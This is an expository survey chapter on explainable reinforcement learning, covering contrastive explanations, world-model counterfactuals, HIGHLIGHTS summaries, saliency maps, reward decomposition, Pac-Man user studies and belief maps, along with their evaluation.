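$$\{\text{forest},\text{goal}\} \,\triangle\, \{\text{trap}\} = \{\text{forest},\text{goal},\text{trap}\}$$

Now the answer can include the trap, as long as the program also records which policy led to it. Swapping the fact and the foil in the relative complement would give only the trap, which for many users would be the best answer. A set also discards quantities, so crossing one forest tile looks the same as crossing ten. If both routes passed through the forest, the explanation could not show that one stayed in it much longer.

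### What 82 people preferred

Van der Waa and colleagues evaluated their approach by surveying 82 people. They showed participants pairs of example explanations for the grid world and asked which one better helped them understand the agent's behaviour. The explanations covered either the next action or the whole policy, and gave either all the consequences or only the contrast with the second-best action or policy, as a relative complement. The researchers also varied whether the learned behaviour served as the fact or the foil.

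Van der Waa and colleagues afterwards asked participants which properties had guided their choices. Participants favoured explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave ample information. The researchers caution that participants may have preferred strategy because the best next action in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. A user whose robot has just done something baffling might well want that action explained first.

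The preference for ample information conflicts with van der Waa and colleagues' reason for using contrasts, which was to limit how much they told the user. But the preference may be due to the small grid, where even a complete list of consequences is short. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested contrasts on agents whose programmers give them explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The contrastive explanations were much shorter than the full ones, and their typical length did not grow as the full explanations got longer. People preferred them only in some scenarios, but there was stronger evidence that they increased people's trust and sense of understanding. According to the same paper, the foil must match what the user expected, for example by having the user specify it. Van der Waa and colleagues' method allows for this, but the foil in their survey was the second-best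 option, not one the participants had chosen.

Their survey measured participants' preferences without testing whether they understood the agent. Participants also gave reasons for their preferences, but such reports may be unreliable, as they were for the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used a more demanding test. Its participants received answers to questions about when agents do something, why they did not do something else, and what could happen next, and were then scored on how many prediction questions they answered correctly. They did better with the new explanations than with a baseline. An equivalent test in the grid world would be to move the traps and ask people which way the agent will go.

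### A simulation the agent never ran

When the agent chooses to go up, it only compares its action values. The simulation runs later, when a user asks for an explanation, and uses a transition model that the agent may never have had. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) say that such explanations "are not sound", a term they define formally, because nothing ties them to the calculation that produced the agent's preference. They add that simulating when the user asks can take a lot of computation or be impossible.

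The method is weakest when it infers an agent's motive from the bad consequence of an alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drove down road A, and concludes that if the alternative would have taken longer, the vehicle chose road A to save time. That conclusion is fair for a planner that compared travel times, but for a learned policy the simulation establishes only that road A was faster. The vehicle may have learned to prefer smoother surfaces, and road A may happen to be both smoother and faster. Travel time is then a justifying reason for the choice, and reporting it as the motivating reason would be a mistake. The templates that van der Waa and colleagues use encourage this mistake because they are written in the first person and so sound like the agent's own thoughts.

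The best argument for explaining an action by its consequences is that many users don't want to know what the agent computed. Van der Waa and colleagues believe that people who are not experts in reinforcement learning mostly want to know what consequences to expect. Someone who sees a robot set off on a detour has to decide whether to stop it, and an accurate forecast helps with that decision more than a faithful account of the robot's calculations. There is a precedent in research on automated planning. As Saulières notes, a survey by Chakraborti and colleagues separates explanations of the planning algorithm from explanations of the plan, since one can explain what a plan will achieve without describing how the program found it.

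This reply works for forecasts, but van der Waa and colleagues also want the consequences to serve as an argument for why the agent behaves as it does. The template makes that claim when it joins the consequences to the action with "because", and a simulation alone can't support it. A modest change of wording would avoid the problem. The agent could say only "this way leads through the forest to the goal, and your way ends in a trap", which makes two predictions that are true or false regardless of why the agent acted.

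Engineers and accident investigators need more than the modest version, because they need to know what the agent had learned to expect. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) list several reasons why a simulation can differ from those expectations, including differences between the training environment and the one where the agent now acts. One can catch some of these cases with fairly little work by adding up the simulated rewards, averaging them over many runs and comparing the result with the value the agent has stored. Once the trap at the fork has gone, for instance, the simulation gives 16 for the short way and the agent still has 8, so the simulated consequences can't be its reason for avoiding that route. Agreement between the two values is weaker evidence, since very different routes can have the same value.

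### Explanations from a learned world model

Some newer agents learn a transition model, usually called a world model, as part of their own training, which seems to bring the simulation closer to the agent. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prominent example, DreamerV3. One neural network learns to predict what follows from each action. Two more, an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates their value, then learn from 16-step sequences that the world model generates. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

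*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3 to explain failures to people who cannot retrain the agent. The world model can already simulate what would have happened if the agent had taken the action the user wanted, but Singh and colleagues think users can often work this out themselves. Users don't know which feature of the situation kept the agent from taking that action, and if they did, they might be able to change that feature. In one of the paper's illustrations, the problem is the colour of a pallet, which the user had not realised mattered to the agent.

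They therefore trained a second model that runs backwards:

$$\text{forward: } \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{reverse: } \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The reverse model learns from the same recorded experience as the forward one, but in the opposite order and without the rewards. To get an explanation for a failure, the user names the action they wanted, and the forward model predicts the state that would have followed. From that state and the action, the reverse model then predicts the state that would have come before. The user sees this earlier state as an image of how the world should have looked for the agent to act as desired.

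For the user study, Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a small two-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, following recipes with ingredients such as lava. They trained each agent in a world that never changed, so that it would fail when they changed something. In four scenarios, they removed an essential object, removed a non-essential one, moved an essential object or blocked access to one. All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four still images from it. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw the image from the reverse model next to each still. Participants had to identify what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

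| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The differences were statistically significant in every scenario. People who saw the extra images were also more satisfied and reported less mental effort. They took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per scenario. They also reported more trust in the system, although they had watched the agent fail four times.

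This is much better evidence than a survey of preferences because participants had to find a right answer. It is less clear whether they learned anything about the policy. The reverse model was trained only on the unchanged world, so its images would tend to show that world before the researchers altered it. A participant could find the missing object by comparing two pictures, without knowing how the agent chooses its actions. The control group received no explanation, so the study does not show whether the reverse model is more helpful than an ordinary forward simulation or a photograph of the original kitchen. Singh and colleagues hope that users can steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

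The reverse model also doesn't guarantee that the agent would do what the user wanted in the state it generates. It learns which states usually come before others, and its training includes no check against the policy. Engineers could easily add this check by giving the generated state to the actor and seeing which action it outputs. The setting was also simple. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied explanations of this type, which present a similar state where the agent would act differently, only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

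The objection of Lin, Lam and Fern still applies, though with less force. DreamerV3's actor learned from the world model's predictions, so those predictions are part of the cause of its policy, unlike those of a separately trained transition model. They are also likely to be out of date in the same way as the policy. If the designers removed the trap at the fork after training, the world model would still predict it, and the user would hear about the trap that the agent had learned to avoid. But Hafner and colleagues state that the agent acts "without lookahead planning", so the actor selects an action without the world model first simulating the consequences. The reverse model is further removed from the agent's choice, because the actor neither uses it when acting nor learned from it.

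## Pac-Man agents: explaining one move or the whole strategy

The people who preferred strategy explanations in van der Waa and colleagues' survey never had to use one. Other researchers have given people tasks with right and wrong answers, and several of them used the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Four larger dots, called power pills, briefly make the ghosts edible, and a ghost is worth far more points than a dot. Researchers can therefore train agents to pursue different goals in the same game and test whether an explanation helps people tell the agents apart.

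### Clips of important moments

People can learn about a strategy by watching an agent play, but this takes a long time and much of what they see is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented a program of that name that picks out short clips, much as scouting agencies make videos of athletes. It scores the importance of each state by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions:

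$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the available actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 9, the score is 1 and the choice hardly matters. If they have Q-values of 10, 8 and −50, the score is 60, because one action would be a disaster. Amir and Amir compare a driver who misses a turn in a city, and can take the next one, with a driver who misses a highway exit.

In their experiments, the program ran each trained agent through 50 simulations, kept five high-scoring states, and showed each as a clip of 40 steps, most of them leading up to the decision. Important states often resemble each other, so Amir and Amir also built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so that the summary doesn't show five nearly identical escapes.

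To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and they scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 on average. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for choosing the better one. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one. In a second experiment, with 48 people, it held for every pair. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents.

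The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early on. Even accurate footage of an agent's behaviour can give the wrong impression if the clips are badly chosen. People also couldn't tell how well a summary had informed them. In the comparison where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips, participants were no more confident with it. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

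Amir and Amir acknowledge a weakness in the score. If an agent is choosing between actions worth 10 and 8, the action worth −50 is irrelevant, so the gap measures how bad a blunder would be rather than how much the choice between the serious options matters. Using the gap between the best and second-best actions instead lowers the score in that example from 60 to 2. Some later Pac-Man studies used this version because the game has redundant actions that always have low values. Both versions rely on the agent's own Q-values, so a badly trained agent may give a low score to the states a person would want to see.

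Viewers never see those values. HIGHLIGHTS shows how an agent behaves but leaves people to work out its goals, so it gives only half of a strategy explanation. Some viewers judged the agents by comparing the agents' play with their own, as in "He went the way I would have."

### Heat maps for a single move

The most popular way to explain a single move in a video game is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image the agent receives to mark the parts that matter most for its decision. Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps and distinguishes three ways to make them. Perturbation methods alter part of the image and record how much the agent's output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Attention methods display the weights of an attention mechanism, a part of some neural networks that gives certain regions of the image more influence than others.

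A simple perturbation method can highlight features that matter to the game but not to the move in question. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced SARFA to avoid this. SARFA gives more weight to features that specifically affect the value of the chosen move, and less to those that mainly affect the values of other moves. In the paper's studies with chess players, SARFA's saliency maps were more useful than those of earlier methods.

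Even a good saliency map shows only which pixels affect the agent's output, so viewers have to guess why those pixels matter. If the map highlights a ghost as Pac-Man turns left, it shows that changing the ghost's pixels would change the output. That would be equally true whether the agent was running away from the ghost or chasing it, though most people would conclude that it was running away.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2020) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps as evidence about agents, and tested some of the resulting claims about agents' behavior. If an agent responds to an object as claimed, altering that object in the game should have predictable effects. The claims often failed this test. As the title suggests, a saliency map is a reasonable source of hypotheses about an agent, but researchers have to test those hypotheses before calling them explanations.

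### Adding an account of the move to the clips

Clips show what an agent does and saliency maps show what affects a move, so the two can be combined to show both. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with random ones, each with and without saliency maps, on tasks that required people to analyse different Pac-Man agents. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips helped with the tasks, and people were more satisfied with them than with the random ones. The maps added little, possibly because a heat map is hard to follow in a moving video.

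In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the maps with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the parts that come from different rewards. A bar chart next to a still image showed, for instance, how much of a move's value came from dots and how much from edible ghosts. They tested this in Pac-Man and in a highway driving simulator. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent prioritised. After screening, 159 people remained in the Pac-Man study and 127 in the highway study.

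The bars improved people's answers in both settings, whereas choosing the states with HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. Overall, combining the two was not significantly better than showing the bars with randomly sampled states. The combination may have helped when the agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged it correctly 55% of the time with the combination, 44% with the bars and random states, and 26% or less with clips alone, though the margins of error for the first two figures overlap.

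Explaining single moves can therefore help people answer a question about strategy, but this test was unusually favourable to that approach. Participants had to rank the agent's priorities, and the bars came close to displaying the ranking. Septon and colleagues concede that the method may have suited the task too well. In the Pac-Man study, they had also determined the correct answers partly by inspecting the agents' Q-values, which were the source of the explanations too. They needed the Q-values because they couldn't tell from the rewards alone what an agent would concentrate on. For example, an agent with no special weighting went mainly for dots, which are worth the least, because the maze contains so many of them.

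### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on four kinds of explanation used in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL). They trained four Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned a point for every dot it ate, and another for every power pill and ghost. A third earned half a point for each time step it survived. The last lost half a point for each step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly. Towers and colleagues included this goal because engineers also need to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to them.

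They then chose 20 game positions and generated explanations of how each agent would act in them. Participants saw a position with an explanation and had to pick the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The explanations came in four formats:

- a video of what the agent had done from a similar position during training
- a description and chart of the rewards the agent expected in each of the next 40 steps
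- a description in words of the agent's next action
- a saliency map made with SARFA

Each of 100 people answered four questions about each format. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how easy it was to identify the goals and how well they understood the goals from the explanation.

| Format | Correct | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
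| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With 400 independent answers, guessing would usually score between about 21% and 29%, so the last two formats did no better than chance. Only the video did significantly better than chance for every goal, with scores from about 40% for the dot-eater to 69% for the ghost-hunter.

Most of the forecasts' success came from the agent that tried to die. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign, and about half did. On the other three goals, the forecasts scored about 30% on average. For the next action, the best result was 46.5%, on the survival agent, but this partly reflects participants' habit of guessing "survive", which they chose in 144 of their 400 answers. They tended to spend longer on the answers they got right, perhaps because they were imagining how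 the action might serve each goal.

The saliency maps misled people more systematically. The most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map can work only if the features people consider important for a given goal are also the ones the neural network uses. Participants apparently inferred a story about the agent from each map, as the researchers whose claims Atrey and colleagues tested had done.

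The ratings were a poor guide to how accurately people answered. People rated the next action almost as highly as the video for helping them understand the agent, although their answers with it were close to chance. They rated the forecasts lowest, although these led to the second most accurate answers. Their confidence in individual answers was little better as a guide. With the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only 28% of those 220 were right. A sentence that names a move is easy to understand, and participants may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent.

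### Time span, medium and reasons

Towers and colleagues point out that the two formats about the longer term beat the two about the next action. But the formats also differ in medium, since they are a video, text with a chart, text alone and a still image. The video beat the forecasts by 18 points although both cover a longer period, so time span can't fully explain the results. To isolate its effect, a study could keep the medium constant, for example by showing people videos of one step and of 40 steps, or by describing each in a sentence.

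The formats also differ in how much they reveal about the agent's goal. When a ghost closes in, the dot-eater and the survival agent will probably make the same move, so even a perfect description of that move wouldn't help a user tell them apart.

The video doesn't give a reason either. A viewer who sees Pac-Man swallow a power pill and turn on the ghosts infers from this behaviour that it wants to eat them. No participants simply watched the trained agent play, so the study doesn't show whether selecting similar episodes from training works better than showing ordinary footage.

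The study's scores are therefore weaker evidence about action explanations than they appear. The next-action format names an action but not the reason for it, and a saliency map marks what influenced the action but not how. If people had read that Pac-Man turned left to catch a ghost before it stopped being edible, many would surely have identified the ghost-hunter. The bars in the study by Septon and colleagues come closer to giving such a reason, and people did much better with them than with clips.

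Even the correct answers are debatable, because they are based on the reward each agent trained on, which may not be what it learned to pursue. Towers and colleagues noticed that the agents occasionally made moves that didn't suit their goals, so a participant who accurately described a badly trained agent's behaviour could have lost marks. They also report that several participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the study should have included more questions and attention checks.

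### How to measure whether an explanation informs

Many researchers don't test their explanations on people. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included user studies. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, and use ratings as a supplement to record people's preferences.

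The simplest test is to ask people to predict the agent's next action. This is easy to mark, but people may guess correctly for other reasons, and researchers learn little from one correct prediction about an agent that needs hundreds of steps to reach its goal. Asking people to identify the goal avoids this problem but requires several agents with different rewards. Researchers can also ask what the agent is trying to achieve in its next few steps. Gyevnar and Towers think this would be very useful to engineers, but know of no objective way to establish the right answer. Another option is to ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. When people and agents work together, researchers can use the team's results as a measure.

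Each test rules out explanations that would give away the answer. If people have to predict the agent's next move, for example, the explanation can't tell them that move, even though a user might like to know it. The choice of test can also determine which method looks best. SARFA did well in chess but came last in the goal study. Everyone knows that a chess agent's goal is to win, so a map of the important pieces can help explain how a move serves that goal. Participants in the goal study did not know the agent's goal, so they lacked the information they needed to interpret such a map.

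None of these tests measures whether an explanation is faithful to the agent's actual reasons. A false account, such as "it avoids traps" for an agent that actually avoids the red paint around them, will pass if it predicts the same behaviour as the true one. The tests reveal more about the agent's reasons when they include situations where a plausible but false account and the true one predict different moves.

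### Describing an agent by its differences from another

If users already know one policy, listing only how a new agent differs from it seems a promising way to shorten an account of the agent's whole strategy. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this in a 20 by 20 grid maze. Participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who goes up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then saw decision trees describing another agent. Complete trees had an action at the end of every branch, while contrastive trees had "same as Alice" wherever the two policies agreed.

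Participants had to predict the agent's next action. Both kinds of tree described the policy almost perfectly, and each came in two sizes, small (four or five endings) and large (nine or ten). When the contrastive tree was large, people answered faster with the complete tree, whatever its size. They also found small complete trees easier to use than contrastive ones. When the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete one, there was no significant difference. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any combination.

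The contrast therefore never helped measurably, probably because it took effort to keep Alice's policy in mind while reading the tree. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrasts to do better when a complete description is too big to follow, but they used only trees that fit on a screen. They also excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results may not apply to people who find decision trees difficult.

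This is weaker evidence against contrastive explanations than it may seem. Participants had only just learned Alice's policy, whereas a user's own expectation takes no effort to remember. The trees also show where the agent differs from Alice but not why, so they don't answer "why this rather than that?". And participants had to predict one agent, not compare two. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Amitai and Amir (2022) in which people were more accurate at choosing the better of two agents after seeing where the agents disagreed than after seeing a separate summary of each. Contrastive explanations seem worth the effort when the user's question is a comparison.

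### Letting users choose what to see

In every method so far, researchers decide what users see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets users request clips of particular behaviour. In the highway version, they use drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. A user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. The tool translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and searches a library of recorded driving for matches. The menus allow about 30,000 different requests.

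Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could use it. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants had to match requests with videos and written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90% were right. Most mistakes came from the rules about what happens during the clip and confusing "behind" with "in front of".

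They then asked 13 graduate students to find a hidden fault. The faulty car drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, when a different policy took over and tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The ASQ-IT group did better and was more inclined to form and test hypotheses. The result is only suggestive with so few people, but there is good reason to expect it, because HIGHLIGHTS selects clips by Q-values, which may not be high or low in the situations that reveal a fault.

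Users can still mislead themselves with such a tool. One student specified both the start and the end of a clip, hoping to see the car fail to reach that end, and the researchers had to explain that the search returns only clips that match both. To look for a link between a trigger and a fault, users have to leave the end unspecified and see how often the fault follows. Users can also describe behaviour only in terms an expert has already defined. Several participants wanted to specify speed and distance, which the menus didn't include.

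### Questions about a move and questions about a strategy

A user can find out which features a particular move depends on more reliably by changing those features than by watching recordings. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) automates this for agents whose state consists of a few separate features. Starting from the state where the agent made the move, the program changes one feature at a time and checks which action the policy selects. It reports all the connected states in which the agent would take the same action, and the smallest changes that would make it take a different one.

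The method was tested on an agent that drives a taxi around a grid. When a fully trained agent was in the same square as its passenger, its decision to pick them up held in only three connected states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square made the agent drive instead. In another state, the decision to drive south was much more stable and held across 125 states. A half-trained agent that wrongly drove north in that state would have chosen a different action after any single change to the state.

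These answers are exact because the program queries the policy itself. They still need interpretation, since a small region can indicate either precision or confusion. Elashkin and Grumberg did not test them on users. They would suit an engineer investigating one strange move better than someone choosing an agent, who needs to know how it behaves in many situations.

For that choice, the best evidence favours selected clips. Splitting an agent's values by reward most directly helped users understand what it was trying to achieve, provided the rewards correspond to purposes they recognise. Video also helped, but viewers have to infer the agent's aim themselves. A saliency map can suggest what to investigate about one move, but people shouldn't rely on it to infer the agent's purpose.

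The user at the fork wants to know why the agent takes the long way, which is a question about both the move and its purpose. Clips of the trained agent would show it taking the long way every time and never meeting the trap. STACHE could report which changes at the fork would make the agent take the short route, but the trap would not appear in the answer if it isn't among the features the agent can see there. A recording from training, if one was kept, could show an early trip down the short route that ended in the trap.

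## Blackjack and taxi agents that record what they expect while learning

A simulation shows where a policy leads in the world that the transition model describes, but not which events the agent learned its values from. Once the trap at the fork has gone, the simulated future no longer matches those events. Yau and colleagues set out to report the events. They call the future that an agent has learned to expect from an action the "intended outcome", and they argue that it has to be recorded during training because nobody can work it out from the trained agent afterwards.

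### What a table of action values leaves out

They prove this with a counterexample in which an agent's path splits into two branches that give the same reward. An agent that expects to take one branch has the same action values as an agent that expects to take the other, so no procedure can determine from the action values alone which states either agent expects to visit.

Values that differ can be just as uninformative. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. A user can't tell from either number whether the drone expects one large reward or several small ones.

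How much the theorem rules out is less clear. The paper by Yau and colleagues concludes that no general method can explain an agent's intended outcomes after training. A reviewer objected that one counterexample shows only that such explanations are not always possible. One counterexample is enough to rule out a general method, which would have to work for every agent. But it shows little about whether a particular agent's intended outcomes can be explained, which depends a lot on what else the investigator knows.

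Suppose an investigator at the fork knows that every step costs 1, and that the short route can end only at the goal, worth 20, or in the trap, worth −20. The agent has stored a value of 11 for the last step, so the investigator can solve for the probability $p$ of the trap:

$$-1 + 20(1-p) - 20p = 11 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.2$$

With a third possible ending, the equation has more than one solution. For example, if some trips ended in a clearing worth nothing, a 40% chance of the clearing and no chance of the trap would also give 11.

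An investigator with the whole table of values and an accurate transition model can trace what the agent will do. They start from the current state, take the action with the largest value, look up where it leads, and repeat. The answer is unique unless two actions tie, as they do in the counterexample, so the theorem doesn't rule out predicting the agent's behaviour. But the investigator still can't tell which transitions the agent went through while learning, how often, or whether they still happen. If the designers have removed the trap, a trace down the short route ends at the goal every time. The investigator can see that the stored 8 is too low for a route worth 16, but not that a trap is the reason.

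A complete log of training would also solve the problem, because an engineer could replay it to build any record the agent did not keep. The theorem therefore matters most when no such log exists.

### Keeping a second table

Yau and colleagues propose a record called a belief map, written $H$. For each state and action, it estimates how often the agent will go on to visit every state and take every action there, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. The map starts at zero and changes after every step, alongside the action values:

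$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the largest Q-value in the new state $s'$. The rule is the same as Q-learning's, except that it counts a visit instead of adding a reward. It is closely related to the successor representation, a record of expected future visits that Peter Dayan proposed in 1993.

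Multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives the action value. With $R$ for the map of rewards, this is $H(s,a)\cdot R = Q(s,a)$. The proof goes one update at a time. Both tables start at zero, so the equation holds at first. If it holds before an update, then multiplying the rule for $H$ by $R$ gives

$$H(s,a)\cdot R \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

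and the right-hand side is exactly the new $Q(s,a)$. The equation therefore holds after that update and every later one. This depends on the two tables having the same starting point, step size and experience. Engineers sometimes give every action a high initial value to encourage an agent to explore, and that would break the equation, because the map contains no visits to account for the extra value.

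A two-state corridor shows how the numbers change. The agent always goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$, where it receives a reward of 2 and the episode ends. The step size is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the agent updates each state as it visits it.

| Episodes completed | $H(s_0)$ on $s_0$ | $H(s_0)$ on $s_1$ | $Q(s_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |

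In the first episode, the agent has nothing stored for $s_1$ when it updates $s_0$. By the second episode, the map for $s_1$ has 0.5 on $s_1$, and the stored value of $s_1$ is 1. The update passes half of each back to $s_0$, so the map for $s_0$ now has 0.25 on $s_1$. Multiplying this by the reward of 2 gives 0.5, which matches the stored value of $s_0$.

The agent has moved on to $s_1$ both times and always will, so an accurate forecast would be 1. The map's 0.25 and the value of 0.5 are both too low because the agent has learned so little. A belief map shows what the agent has learned, which can differ from what will happen.

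At the fork, a belief map would show the user the trap. After enough training, the map for the short route would have about 0.8 on the goal and 0.2 on the trap, if both count as states with their own rewards. An agent that had learned about a smaller prize of 12 would have the same values but a different map.

Yau and colleagues also make contrastive explanations by comparing the maps for two actions. Subtracting the short route's map from the long route's and multiplying by the rewards shows that the long route gains 4 from reaching the goal more often and 4 from avoiding the trap, but loses 4 on extra steps. The net gain of 4 is the whole difference between 12 and 8. If the designers removed the trap, the map would keep showing it until the agent tried the short route again.

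The belief map doesn't show when the agent expects to reach each state. Discounting also makes distant states look unlikely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state the agent is certain to reach in ten steps gets about 0.35, the same as a state it has a 35% chance of reaching immediately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) avoids this by making a separate forecast for each future step, up to a fixed limit. But it trains these forecasts on a policy that is already finished and checks them against an exact calculation of what that policy will do. The forecasts are therefore better than a belief map for predicting what the agent will do, but they don't show what its values were based on.

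### A blackjack agent that expects to go bust

Blackjack players draw cards to get as close to 21 as they can, and lose if they go over ("go bust"). On each turn they either hit (take another card) or stick with what they have. Yau and colleagues trained an agent on a small, fixed set of experience and compared its belief map with a simulation. The agent expected to go bust more often than the simulation showed, so it stuck early.

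A small sample could cause this. A player who draws a card on a total of 12, with no ace counting as 11, goes bust on a ten or a picture card. These make up 4 of the 13 ranks, so the risk is about 31%. If the agent made ten such draws and went bust on five of them, it would learn as if the risk were 50%.

The agent's caution would be hard to understand from the simulation alone. The belief map shows that the agent overestimates its risk of going bust, which suggests giving it more experience without changing the rewards. Comparing the total simulated reward with the stored value would have shown that something was wrong, but would not have identified this overestimate.

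Yau and colleagues made this comparison in response to the reviewer quoted above, who had asked what a belief map adds to simulating the agent. The reviewer accepted that the two can differ and thought the difference probably matters in practice, but objected that the example showed only that someone can engineer such a case. The conference's summary of the paper's reviews also included a request for experiments showing that the mismatch arises in the real world.

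The reviewer also asked what the belief map adds when an agent learns from a fixed set of data, since one can build a transition model from the same data. A model based on the ten draws in the example would also give a risk of 50%, so simulating with it should produce much the same forecast as the belief map. The map's main advantage is that it is still available when an agent learns by playing and discards each hand afterwards, which leaves no data for building a transition model.

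### Cart-pole, taxis and neural networks

Yau and colleagues also tested belief maps on two standard problems. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. In the taxi problem, the agent drives through a small grid to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. The researchers used agents that store action values in a table as well as deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate those values with a neural network.

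The cart-pole maps looked reasonable, though the DQN agent's were blurrier. The taxi maps showed the squares that each agent expected to drive through, and Yau and colleagues reported that the DQN agent had a bias. The same reviewer could not find this bias in the figure and wanted an example of a map revealing something surprising about an agent. The blackjack comparison is one, but the cart-pole and taxi results mainly show that the maps look sensible when the agent behaves sensibly. Another reviewer asked for evidence that the maps are useful to their intended users, and the paper has no user study.

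Size is a more serious obstacle. The standard taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, so a table of action values needs 3,000 entries. A full belief map needs an entry for every pair of those entries, or 9 million. Towers and colleagues say that nobody has shown this approach to work in complex environments, where people most need explanations.

Larger problems therefore need a neural network to estimate the map, but the proof no longer applies then because it relies on every update changing one entry in each table by matching amounts. When a neural network learns from one state, its estimates for other states change too, and the estimated map and action values can become inconsistent with each other.

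An engineer can still check whether the map adds up to the action value. A mismatch means the map is wrong, but a map that passes may also be wrong, because many maps give the same total. In the corridor, $s_0$ gives no reward, so a map with 50 on $s_0$ would pass. In the taxi problem, every ordinary move has the same penalty, so a map with the right number of moves through the wrong squares would also pass. With tables, the map is reliable because it is learned from the same steps as the values, which is also why it adds up to the action value.

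Another drawback is that someone has to decide to keep a belief map before training starts. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to answer questions about trained agents, relies on forward simulation instead because it doesn't require retraining the agent. But forward simulation requires a simulation model, which may not be available in real applications.

### Ascribing intentions from behaviour

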